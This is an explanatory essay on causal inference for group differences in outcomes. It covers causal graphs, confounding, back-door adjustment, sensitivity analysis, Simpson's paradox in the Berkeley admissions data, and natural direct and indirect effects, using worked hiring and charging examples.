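# Causal effect and conditional association: why a group difference in outcomes mixes causal and non-causal paths

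## Basic ideas: conditional distributions, causal graphs and interventions

A group difference in outcomes is a gap between the rates at which two groups of people get something, such as a job, a university place or a fine. The groups may differ by race, sex, religion or another protected attribute, which is a characteristic on which discrimination is illegal or considered wrong. Such gaps are fairly easy to measure but harder to interpret, because quite different arrangements of cause and effect can produce the same gap. Causal inference, the study of what would follow from changing something, provides terms for distinguishing these arrangements.

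An employer might hire religious believers and non-believers at different rates. Hiring records show how outcomes differ between the two groups as they are. Working out how outcomes would differ if only belief and the things it affects were changed requires an account of how people came to hold their beliefs and how the employer made its decisions.

Some notation helps to keep the questions apart. Let A be the attribute, with A = 1 for a believer and A = 0 for a non-believer, and let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the employer hires the applicant. The conditional distribution P(Y|A) gives the probability of each outcome within each group. As Y has only two values here, two numbers settle it: the hiring rate among believers, P(Y=1|A=1), and the hiring rate among non-believers, P(Y=1|A=0). The group difference is

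P(Y=1|A=1) − P(Y=1|A=0).

If P(Y|A) varies with A at all, the attribute A and the outcome Y are conditionally associated, whatever produced the association.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, Judea Pearl (2009) calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, as correlation and regression can, and causal if that distribution alone is not enough to define it, as with effect and confounding. One of Pearl's opening examples of a causal question is whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination. A probability distribution describes a population under the conditions that held, and the laws of probability do not determine how the distribution would change under other conditions. Working that out requires an assumption about what would stay the same, however much data of the same kind is collected.

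### Causal graphs and their paths

A causal graph records such assumptions. Each variable is a point. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second, while a missing arrow asserts that there is no direct effect. Most of the graph's assumptions are therefore in its missing arrows. The graph has no cycles, so following the arrows forward from a variable never leads back to it.

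The hiring example comes from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019). In their version, an applicant's education influences religious participation, and the employer decides based only on education. Education (C) is a common cause, or confounder, of belief and hiring, which makes them dependent even if neither affects the other.

A fuller version adds two things. Suppose that believers hear of vacancies through their congregation, so that belief affects whether an applicant comes with a referral, M, and the referral affects hiring. M is then an intermediate variable, or mediator. Suppose also that the employer may respond to belief itself. The graph now has three routes between belief and hiring:

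- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A ← C → Y

A path is a route from one variable to another that follows arrows in either direction and visits no variable twice. On a causal path from A to Y, every arrow points towards Y, as in A → Y and A → M → Y. A back-door path from A to Y begins with an arrow pointing into A, as in A ← C → Y. Education, for example, affects both belief and hiring, so the back-door path through it does not transmit any effect of belief on hiring.

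We generally cannot tell from the data which variables are common causes and which are intermediate. Education and referral are each associated with both belief and hiring, and Pearl points out that an intermediate variable satisfies the usual statistical description of a confounder (something associated with both the treatment and the outcome) without confounding anything.

### When a path is open and when it is blocked

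A path produces an association between its two ends only if it is open. Whether it is open depends on the directions of its arrows and on which variables the analyst holds fixed. Holding a variable fixed means looking only at people who have the same value of it. There are three cases, one for each way two neighbouring arrows can meet.

In a chain such as belief → referral → hiring, the path is open unless we hold the middle variable fixed. Belief changes the chance of a referral, which changes the chance of being hired, so belief and hiring are associated. Among applicants who all have a referral, this path contributes nothing to the association because referral status does not vary.

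A fork has a common cause in the middle. In Chiappa and Isaac's example, age affects both how much people exercise each week and how healthy their hearts are. People who exercise more would therefore tend to differ in heart health from people who exercise less, even if exercise had no effect on the heart. This path is also open by default, and comparing only people of the same age blocks it.

A collider is a variable on a path into which two of the path's arrows point. Unlike other variables on a path, it blocks the path unless the analyst holds it fixed. Chiappa and Isaac imagine a music degree with a test at the start and another at the end. Discriminatory examiners mark women down on the first test, and musical aptitude also affects the score, which gives sex → first score ← aptitude. Sex and aptitude are unrelated across all the students, but among students with the same first score,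 women have more aptitude on average because they reached that score despite being marked down. Aptitude also affects the final score, so women will tend to do better on the final test than men who had the same first score, even though the two sexes do equally well on it overall.

Holding fixed an effect of the collider also opens the path. If a scholarship depended on the first score, sex and aptitude would be associated among scholarship holders in much the same way.

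A longer path is open only if no variable along it blocks it. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path, so the same variable can be a collider on one path and an ordinary link on another. If education affected referrals as well as belief and hiring, M would still be the middle of the chain A → M → Y, but it would also be a collider on A → M ← C → Y. An analyst who compared only referred applicants would then block the chain and open the other path.

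These rules give sufficient but not necessary conditions for independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry explains. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, but they can also be independent when two open paths cancel. For example, the employer might disfavour believers directly while believers' education worked in their favour, and the hiring rates could be equal. Statisticians call the assumption that no such cancellation occurs faithfulness. Wang and colleagues report that exact violations are vanishingly rare among distributions drawn at random from those a graph allows, but that near-violations can make up a substantial share. With a finite number of applicants, a near-cancellation looks much like an exact one, so a hiring gap of zero is weak evidence that belief has no effect.

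A further limit, which matters more for group differences, is that a chain and a fork can imply the same independences. Suppose belief and hiring are associated overall but independent among applicants who share the value of some third variable. This pattern fits a chain through that variable and a fork from it equally well. Wang and colleagues call graphs that imply the same independences Markov equivalent. No test of independence on observational data can separate them, though further assumptions about the form of the relationships sometimes can. The chain and the fork differ only in what would happen if somebody changed belief, because the whole hiring gap is an effect of belief in the chain and none of it is in the fork.

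### Interventions

An intervention on A sets its value from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into A and leaving the rest unchanged. P(Y|do(A=a)) denotes the distribution Y would have if A were set to a for everyone in the population. The causal effect of A on Y is how this distribution changes with a.

What stays the same is easiest to see by writing the population as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given the variables that directly affect it. For the hiring graph with its three routes,

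P(C, A, M, Y) = P(C) · P(A|C) · P(M|A) · P(Y|A, M, C).

Setting A to a removes the factor P(A|C), since education no longer has any say in who believes, and puts a in place of A elsewhere:

P(C, M, Y | do(A=a)) = P(C) · P(M|A=a) · P(Y|A=a, M, C).

Under the intervention, education keeps the distribution it had in the whole population. Referrals and the employer still respond to belief as they did before. In the observed population, believers and non-believers differ in education, so a comparison of their hiring rates includes the influence of that difference as well as any effect of belief.

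The assumption that the other factors survive the intervention untouched goes by the names of autonomy and modularity, and it is a substantive one. Wang and colleagues mention medical cases in which it may fail, for instance because giving a treatment changes how patients behave or how doctors measure the outcome. For hiring, it would fail if a change in applicants' beliefs led the employer to adopt a different hiring rule. (Whether it makes sense at all to speak of setting a person's race or sex is a separate and contested matter.)

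Another notation describes the same thing for each applicant. Y(1) is the outcome an applicant would have if A were 1, and Y(0) is the outcome the same applicant would have if A were 0. These are called the applicant's potential outcomes, and we can observe at most one of them. The probability that Y(a) = 1 across the population equals P(Y=1|do(A=a)).

### The causal effect as a restricted conditional distribution

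Chiappa and Isaac write that the causal effect of A on Y can be seen as "the conditional distribution of ...". Chiappa and Gillam (2018) had used nearly the same words a year earlier in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, apply the idea to the smallest graph that shows the difference between association and effect, with one arrow A → Y and one common cause C. In this graph, P(Y|A) measures what passes along both A → Y and A ← C → Y, while the causal effect measures only what passes along A → Y.

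A path from A to Y that starts with an arrow out of A is causal if every later arrow also points forward. If some arrow points backward, two arrowheads meet at the variable where the direction first changes. That variable is a collider, and it blocks the path unless we hold it or one of its consequences fixed. So if we hold nothing fixed, the only non-causal paths that can be open are those that start with an arrow into A, called back-door paths. An intervention on A deletes the arrows into A. Any association between A and Y in the remaining graph therefore comes from causal paths, and the conditional distribution of Y given A in that altered population is the causal effect.

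The word "restricted" can be slightly misleading, because it describes an operation on the graph, not a way of sorting the hiring records. We have to specify the graph before we can work out the restricted distribution, but then we can often do so from ordinary data.

If no back-door path is open, the graph guarantees that P(Y|A) and P(Y|do(A)) are equal. (They could also be equal by coincidence, if two open back-door paths happened to cancel.) A randomised trial has no back-door paths by design, because when a coin toss decides who gets a drug, nothing else about the patients affects who gets it. The condition can also hold without an experiment. Chiappa and Isaac discuss a graph of university admissions in which sex affects the choice of department and perhaps the decision itself, and no arrow points into sex. If that graph is correct, the entire gap in admission rates is an effect of sex,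 through one causal path or another. In their hiring graph, education is the only link between belief and the job, so a gap of the same size would include no effect of belief.

Equality also requires that the way people entered the data has not distorted the comparison. The usual problem is selection on a consequence of A. Analysing only the people who passed some filter conditions on that filter. Suppose a researcher recruits former applicants through a professional network that both believers and people with jobs are more likely to join. Membership is a collider between belief and hiring, so the two can be associated within the network even if they are unrelated among all applicants. Sampling only referred applicants causes a different problem by blocking the causal path through referrals. If network membership depended on belief and nothing else connected with hiring, the sample would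 contain too many believers, but the hiring rate within each group would not be distorted.

According to *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), Bareinboim and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under standard assumptions, selected data yield the population's P(Y|A) if and only if Y is independent of selection given A. Meeting this condition recovers only the observed association, so an open back-door path still has to be dealt with separately.

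## How a common cause creates a group difference

In the hiring graph, education affects both religious belief and the employer's decision, so some of the hiring gap may come from education alone. To find out how much, we can write the observed hiring rate and the hiring rate under an intervention as averages of the same numbers.

Let C = 1 for an applicant with high education and C = 0 for one with low education. Each combination of belief and education has its own hiring rate, P(Y=1|A=a, C=c). The observed rate for a group averages these rates using the education levels in that group:

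P(Y=1|A=a) = Σ_c P(Y=1|A=a, C=c) · P(C=c|A=a).

For the rate under an intervention, take the product of mechanisms without the factor P(A|C) and sum over referral status. Referrals depend only on belief in this graph, so the factors that involve M combine into P(Y=1|A=a, C=c), which leaves

P(Y=1|do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(Y=1|A=a, C=c) · P(C=c).

Only the weights differ. The observed rate uses the education levels of the group, and the rate under intervention uses those of the whole population. Subtracting the second from the first gives the whole contribution of confounding to the group's hiring rate. With two levels of education, it reduces to a product:

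[P(Y=1|A=a, C=1) − P(Y=1|A=a, C=0)] · [P(C=1|A=a) − P(C=1)].

The first factor is the difference education makes to hiring within the group. The second is how much the group's education differs from the population's. If either is zero, education adds nothing to the group difference.

*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) uses a rule for linear relationships. If every variable has a variance of one, the association between attribute and outcome is a sum over the open paths, and each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it. A common cause therefore adds its coefficient on the attribute times its coefficient on the outcome. In the paper's example, wealthier candidates tend to be more conservative and to attend more reputable universities. Both coefficients are positive, so conservatives would be selected more often even if political belief had no influence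 on selection.

### Back-door adjustment

Every term in the formula for P(Y=1|do(A=a)) is an ordinary frequency. An analyst who has recorded education can therefore work out the effect of belief without changing anybody's beliefs. This calculation is back-door adjustment, and C in the formula can stand for several variables at once. Chiappa and Isaac give two conditions for using a set of variables C in this way:

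1. A does not affect any variable in C, directly or through other variables.
2. C blocks every back-door path from A to Y.

To see why these are enough, write the rate under intervention as

P(Y=1|do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(Y=1|do(A=a), C=c) · P(C=c|do(A=a)).

An intervention on belief changes only belief and its consequences. By the first condition, C is not one of those consequences, so the last factor is P(C=c). For the other factor, if we delete every arrow out of A, only back-door paths can transmit an association between A and Y, and by the second condition C blocks them all. So at a fixed level of C, any association between A and Y in the original graph must come through the arrows out of A. The hiring rate among believers at that level is therefore the rate we would see if we made every applicant there a believer, and we can replace P(Y=1|do(A=a), C=c) with P(Y=1|A=a, C=c).

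The first condition rules out adjusting for referrals, which are an intermediate variable. The second can fail even when the analyst has measured an obvious common cause, because education may be a collider on a longer path. Suppose that parents' faith affects both an applicant's belief and education, while family wealth affects both education and hiring. Comparing people with the same education blocks belief ← education → hiring, but it opens

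belief ← parents' faith → education ← family wealth → hiring.

Among equally educated applicants, those from devout families would then differ in wealth from the others. Chiappa and Isaac give a graph of this shape and point out that the path closes again if the additional cause of the outcome, here family wealth, is also held fixed. Holding parents' faith fixed along with education would also close it. An analyst may therefore be able to choose which variable to measure, but needs the graph to identify the options.

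The data must also contain people to compare, a requirement statisticians call overlap. If no highly educated believers applied, the records give no value for P(Y=1|A=1, C=1), and the formula cannot be used without a further assumption. In an early version of the hiring example, from *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) imagine a rejected applicant suing a company that hires solely on education. They put the difference in hiring rates between believers and non-believers at 1, although the effect of belief is zero. Taken literally, that means the company hired everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so belief and education coincided exactly, leaving no overlap. A court with only the hiring records could not have told a rule based on education from one based on belief.

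### The hiring example in numbers

Overlap is not a problem if education and belief are only loosely related. Suppose that half of all applicants have high education, and that 20% of them are believers, compared with 60% of applicants with low education:

P(C=1) = 0.5, P(A=1|C=1) = 0.2, P(A=1|C=0) = 0.6.

The employer hires 70% of applicants with high education and 20% of those with low education, whatever their beliefs. (To keep to one common cause, suppose for now that referrals make no difference.)

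Believers make up 40% of all applicants, and a quarter of them have high education, since 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.25. Among non-believers the share is two thirds. The hiring rates are therefore

- believers: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.325
- non-believers: 0.667 × 0.7 + 0.333 × 0.2 = 0.533

and the gap is −0.208. Under an intervention, both groups get the population's weights of one half each. The hiring rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 whether everyone is a believer or nobody is, so belief has no effect.

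Suppose the employer now penalises belief, reducing a believer's chance of being hired by 0.1 at each level of education. The observed rate for believers falls to 0.225 and the gap widens to −0.308. The rate under do(A=1) falls to 0.35, so the effect is −0.10. About two thirds of the gap still comes from education.

A third version swaps the two shares, so that 60% of highly educated applicants and only 20% of the others are believers, and raises the penalty to 0.15. The difference in education now favours believers.

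| Version | High education, believers | High education, non-believers | Believers hired | Non-believers hired | Gap | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.325 | 0.533 | −0.208 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.225 | 0.533 | −0.308 | −0.10 |
| Shares swapped, penalty of 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.425 | 0.367 | +0.058 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the employer hires believers more often than non-believers, even though belief lowers each believer's chance of being hired by 15 percentage points. An employer with these records could truthfully report that believers did better than average.

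In each version, the gap is the effect plus a confounding term, which is −0.208 in the first two rows and +0.208 in the third. The two simply add because the penalty is the same at both levels of education. The gap can have the opposite sign from the effect when the confounding term opposes the effect and is larger in size. This reversal is one form of Simpson's paradox, though the paradox's best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, involves an intermediate variable instead of a common cause.

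Nearly equal rates can also hide a causal effect. The blog post *Causality, Fairness, and Statistical Parity* gives the example of a company whose hiring algorithm uses education and prior convictions. It hires 29.2% of applicants without a conviction and 28.8% of those with one. Most applicants with a conviction did not finish high school, while nearly all the others did. After adjusting for education, the hiring rate would be 26% if nobody had a conviction and 12% if everybody had one, an average effect of −14 percentage points. This average combines opposite effects, because a conviction lowers a high-school graduate's chance of being hired from 30% to 5% but raises a non-graduate's from 10% to 40%.

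The post also considers the graph with one arrow reversed, so that convictions affect education. Education is then an intermediate variable, there is no back-door path, and the effect of a conviction equals the observed difference of less than half a percentage point. The frequencies are the same in both cases, so anyone who calls the algorithm harmful or harmless on this evidence is assuming whether the conviction or the education came first.

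### Which attributes can have a common cause with the outcome

A common cause has to affect the attribute, which is easy to imagine for some attributes and hard for others. A person's religion depends on things such as schooling, parents and place of residence, many of which also affect their job prospects. Nationality has such causes too, since people migrate for work and some later naturalise. Disability can also have them. Years of heavy manual work, for example, may injure someone's back and also leave them without the experience an office employer wants.

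Sex at birth is close to the opposite extreme. The Japanese study *Pregnancy bias toward boys or girls*, covering 62,718 women, found 1.068 boys per girl among children born after one boy and 1.039 among those born after one girl, a difference that chance could easily explain. A clearer contrast appeared only among mothers who already had more than two children, all of the same sex, with 1.112 boys per girl after boys and 0.972 after girls. Evidence on the mother's age is mixed. *Cross sectional study in China* found more girls among mothers over 35, but also cites data on 549,048 births in Scotland that showed no association with age.

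Even the largest of these contrasts would produce little confounding. The Japanese ratios of 1.112 and 0.972 correspond to 52.7% and 49.3% boys. Suppose half of all families had a trait that shifted the chance of a boy by that much, and that the trait raised the chance of being hired as much as high education does in the example. The trait would be about 3.4 percentage points more common among men than among women. The resulting gap in hiring would be 0.5 × 0.034, or about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 21 points for belief and education.

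When men and women from one population have different hiring rates, nearly all of the gap is an effect of sex by some causal path, possibly a long one through schooling and choice of occupation. This may not hold if people entered the data selectively or if the dataset pools several countries. In pooled data, country can be a common cause of sex and hiring, because it affects both job prospects and, where parents select for boys, the sex ratio.

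Common causes are harder to identify for race. Nothing in a person's life causes their race the way schooling can cause belief, but race and family circumstances at birth share a history. According to the review *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race because of earlier social and historical processes, whereas position in adulthood is more plausibly an intermediate variable. Kaufman and Cooper, whom the review quotes, argue more strictly that race is fixed before any measurement of a person's social position, so adjusting for any such measurement may remove part of the effect of race.

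In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) offer a way to interpret the coefficient for race in a regression that adjusts for family background. If the regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, the coefficient is the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of early socioeconomic status. This interpretation requires imagining an intervention on socioeconomic status, but not a change in anyone's race.

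We can apply this to the second version of the hiring example by letting A stand for race and C for family circumstances. The gap is −0.308. If the disadvantaged group had the other group's distribution of C, its hiring rate would rise from 0.225 to 0.667 × 0.6 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.433. Equalising circumstances would therefore remove 0.208 of the gap and leave −0.10. These figures match the earlier ones but rest on a different assumption, that family circumstances and hiring have no unmeasured common cause within each racial group. An unmeasured cause of race itself no longer matters. The two calculations would give different figures if the penalty varied with C, because the earlier one weights by the whole population's distribution of C and this one by the advantaged group's.

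A third approach is to study race as the decision-maker perceives it. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) examines prosecutors who read a police report and then decide whether to charge the person arrested. An experimenter could change the race stated in the report, so it is clear what intervening on perceived race would mean. A person's criminal record may partly be a consequence of race, but the prosecutor's perception of race does not affect it. Race affects that perception and is associated with the record, and the record affects the charge. The record therefore lies on a back-door path between perceived race and the charge, and the analyst has to adjust for it. The same applies to perceived sex, although sex at birth has almost no common causes of its own.

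Gaebler and colleagues analysed felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. Adjusting for criminal history, alleged offences and other features of the case reduced the difference from about 6 percentage points to 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment, the rate was 0.8 points lower for Black people, with a confidence interval that included zero. These estimates cover only the charging decision, so they leave out any discrimination that affected the arrest or the criminal record.

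### Common causes missing from the data

Adjustment can remove confounding only from variables that the analyst has measured or can block indirectly. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes omitted-variable bias as the norm in discrimination studies. For example, prosecutors may see a witness statement that the researcher never sees.

Gaebler and colleagues used simulated data to test what happens when an analysis omits a relevant variable. In their artificial county, prosecutors' decisions depended on race, criminal history and the officer's report, and the reports on Black people tended to be less incriminating. When the analysis included the reports, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of discrimination 94% to 96% of the time, close to the intended rate. Without the reports, the analysis underestimated discrimination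 in every setting, and the intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time. Each dataset had 100,000 people, and a larger one would have narrowed the intervals without correcting the underestimate.

A sensitivity analysis starts from the possibility of an omission and asks how strong the missing common cause would have to be to account for the result. Suppose A has no effect and one unmeasured factor produces the whole gap. The factor is present in a share p₁ of one group and p₀ of the other, and the outcome rate is r₁ with it and r₀ without it. The gap is then

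(r₁ − r₀) · (p₁ − p₀).

Neither bracket can exceed 1 in size, so each must be at least as large as the gap. To explain all of a 21-point gap, a factor would have to change the hiring rate by at least 21 points, and its frequency would have to differ between the groups by at least as much. A similar bound holds for ratios. If one group has the outcome k times as often, a factor that raises the outcome rate must be at least k times as common in that group to explain the whole difference. In the first hiring example, non-believers are hired 1.64 times as often as believers, and high education is 2.67 times as common among them, so education meets this bound.

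*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) recounts how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the ratio argument in 1959. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so Cornfield's group replied that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain this difference, which they thought implausible. Researchers later found a genetic variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, but it raised the odds of cancer only 1.7-fold, far too little to explain the association.

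Zhang and Small recommend taking the end of a published confidence interval nearest to zero and asking whether unmeasured factors could plausibly create a difference of that size. Readers can do this without the original data. For the charging gap between men and women, that end is 1.4 percentage points. By the product formula, an unmeasured fact about cases that raised the chance of a charge by 20 points would create this difference if it were 7 points more common among arrested men than among otherwise similar arrested women. That seems easy to imagine, so the evidence that prosecutors treated men more harshly is rather fragile.

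Even a large group difference can be due to a common cause. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients given vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than similar patients without it, with an interval from 100 to 220 days. They had matched patients on age, sex and the site of the cancer but not on the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier. Later randomised trials found no benefit. A small difference can be fairly convincing evidence of a causal effect if the attribute that defines the groups arises haphazardly. Zhang and Small give the example of people who lost a spouse or child in a crash that was not the driver's fault. By this reasoning, a common cause is a less likely explanation for a hiring gap between the sexes than for an equal gap between religions.

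Comparing the hypothetical factor with a measured one can make the judgement more concrete. In a study of women's schooling that Zhang and Small discuss, the death of a sibling was associated with 0.52 fewer years of education. The researchers had not recorded whether the dead sibling was disabled, which might affect both the death and the survivor's schooling. They had recorded whether the woman's mother gave birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years. A reader who thinks a sibling's disability matters no more than teenage motherhood can conclude that the death itself reduced schooling. Sampling error still leaves this uncertain, because the upper limit for teenage motherhood (0.38) slightly exceeds the lower limit for a sibling's death (0.34).

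Such comparisons are less secure when the measured variables are only proxies, as years of schooling are for what an applicant has learned. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, show for linear regression that a strong association between the exposure and the proxies can make the result more sensitive to the remaining confounding. After adjustment, the comparison uses only the variation in the exposure that the proxies do not predict. If little of that variation remains, a small unmeasured difference can change the estimate a lot. Smoking has become more closely tied to socioeconomic position, and Dalal and colleagues found that estimates of its effect on lung cancer are more sensitive to unmeasured confounding in recent data. In the hiring example, if schooling predicted belief almost perfectly, the adjusted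 estimate would depend on the few highly educated believers and the few non-believers with little education, who may be unusual in ways that the records do not show.

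## Direct and indirect causal paths

In the second version of the hiring example, where the employer penalises believers, the effect of belief after adjustment for education was −0.10. This may be the sum of the effects along two causal paths in the full graph, the arrow A → Y and the path through referrals, A → M → Y. The two effects can have opposite signs.

Suppose that 70% of believers and 20% of non-believers have a referral, and that a referral raises anyone's chance of getting the job by 0.1. Belief then adds (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.05 to an applicant's chances through referrals. Since the total effect of belief is −0.10, the employer's own response to belief must lower those chances by 0.15. The earlier hiring rates stay the same. The employer hires 68% of highly educated non-believers without a referral and 78% of those with one, which averages to the 70% used before. For non-believers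 with low education, the rates are 18% and 28%, which average to 20%.

The relevant figure is −0.10 for whether belief is a handicap in getting this job, and −0.15 for how the employer treats believers. A comparison adjusted only for education would understate the −0.15 by a third.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known data on this problem come from the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to its 101 graduate departments and programmes. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, who published an analysis in *Science* in 1975, looked for the departments responsible for the gap. Each department chose its own students, so any unfair advantage for men should have shown up in particular departments' decisions.

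It mostly did not. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, gives the figures for the six largest departments, which together received over a third of all applications:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
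| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and in the other two the men's rate was only 3 or 4 percentage points higher. Yet across all six combined, the men's rate was about 14 points higher, because men applied more often to departments with high admission rates. Departments A and B admitted well over half of their applicants, and they received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's.

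Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared the situation to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh, and Zeitler repeats the image in *Causality, AI and Ethics*. The fish are all the same size. If most of the females swim towards the fine mesh and most of the males towards the coarse one, more males get through, although a fish's sex doesn't affect whether it can pass through either mesh.

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern holds in every subgroup, or nearly every one, but reverses in the total. Edward Simpson wrote about it in 1951, but Pearl traces it to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. All three described associations that disappear. Cohen and Nagel noted in 1934 that an association can also change sign, and Colin Blyth called this a paradox in 1972.

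The University of Pennsylvania page combines the six department comparisons into one admission rate per sex. For both men and women, it weights each department's admission rate by that department's share of all 4,526 applicants, so department A gets a weight of 933/4,526. The reweighted admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

The original study examined 85 departments and found a statistically significant difference against women in four of them and against men in six. After pooling the departments and adjusting for how hard each was to enter, it found a small but statistically significant advantage for women. Bickel and his co-authors concluded that admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination against women. They attributed the overall gap in admissions to upbringing and schooling that steered women towards graduate fields with more applicants per place, less funding,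 fewer completed degrees and poorer job prospects. The admissions data support the first conclusion better than the second, because they show that women applied to different departments from men but include no information on the reasons.

### The same arithmetic for a different quantity

The reweighted rates come from the formula

Σ_m P(Y=1|A=a, M=m) · P(M=m),

which is back-door adjustment with department in the place of education. The Pennsylvania page accordingly says that the choice of major confounded the effect of sex, and the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox* uses Berkeley as an example of a confounding variable.

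By the definitions used here, department is an intermediate variable rather than a confounder, because applicants' sex influences which department they apply to, and not the reverse. Sex shares almost no causes with other variables, so the raw gap is already close to the total effect of sex on admission among these applicants, leaving aside how they came to apply at all. Reweighting removes the part of the gap that runs through the choice of department, so it estimates a direct effect rather than correcting the raw gap.

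Both figures are therefore correct answers to different questions. Being a woman lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 14 percentage points in the six departments and by almost 10 across the campus. If women and men had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates, women's overall rate would have been about 4 points higher than men's. Calling department a confounder suggests that the 14-point gap is not a real effect of being a woman, which matters if one thinks a university bears some responsibility for who applies where. One cannot determine from the calculation whether it does, because that is a question about fairness.

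### Natural direct and indirect effects

One way to define a direct effect is to fix the intermediate variable at the same value for everybody and then change A. This is the controlled direct effect:

P(Y=1|do(A=1, M=m)) − P(Y=1|do(A=0, M=m)).

The controlled direct effect can differ for each value of the mediator M, which here is the department. If no unmeasured variable confounds the comparison, the Berkeley table shows that the controlled direct effect of being a woman on the admission rate is +20 percentage points in department A and −4 in department E. An indirect effect cannot be defined by holding a variable fixed in this way, because no variable can be fixed to block the direct path from sex (A) to admission (Y).

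Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, got round this by letting A take different values on different paths. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome an applicant would have if A were a while M took whatever value it would have had under a′. With A = 0 as the baseline, the two effects are

- natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

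where E is the average over the population, which for a yes-or-no outcome is just the rate. In the direct effect, the attribute changes and the intermediate variable stays where it would have been anyway. In the indirect effect, only the intermediate variable responds.

In Pearl's hiring example, with men as the baseline, the natural direct effect of sex is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect predicts the gap that would remain if employers could not learn an applicant's sex, since the only differences left would be in qualifications.

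Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) directly. As Pearl explains, following Robins and Greenland, an experimenter would have to observe the same person under A = 0 to find out the value of M, and then again under A = 1 with M held at that value. Ordinary randomised groups do not allow this. Frequencies can still provide the answer if A, M and Y have no unmeasured common causes. The natural direct effect is then

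Σ_m [P(Y=1|A=1, M=m) − P(Y=1|A=0, M=m)] · P(M=m|A=0),

and the natural indirect effect is

Σ_m P(Y=1|A=0, M=m) · [P(M=m|A=1) − P(M=m|A=0)].

If there is a measured common cause such as education, the analyst does the same sums at each level of it and averages.

For the six Berkeley departments, let A = 1 for women. The formulas need only four rates, which combine each sex's admission rates with each sex's choice of departments:

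| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Women's admission rates | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The top left and bottom right cells are the actual rates for men and women, and the other two are hypothetical. The natural direct effect of being a woman is 51.5 − 44.5 = +7.0 points, and the natural indirect effect is 30.3 − 44.5 = −14.2 points. They add up to −7.2, but the total effect is −14.2.

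The reason is that the effect of sex on the decision varied between departments. Women's one large advantage was in department A, which received 31% of men's applications and 6% of women's. That advantage matters a lot if we imagine women applying where men did, but very little if we use the departments where women actually applied. To make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, we have to switch the baseline for one of them. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the indirect effect as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row, −21.2. Adding the direct effect of +7.0 gives the total effect of −14.2.

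Pearl's example of a drug and aspirin is an extreme case. The drug causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient receives the drug but aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, the patient does not recover, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect is a recovery.

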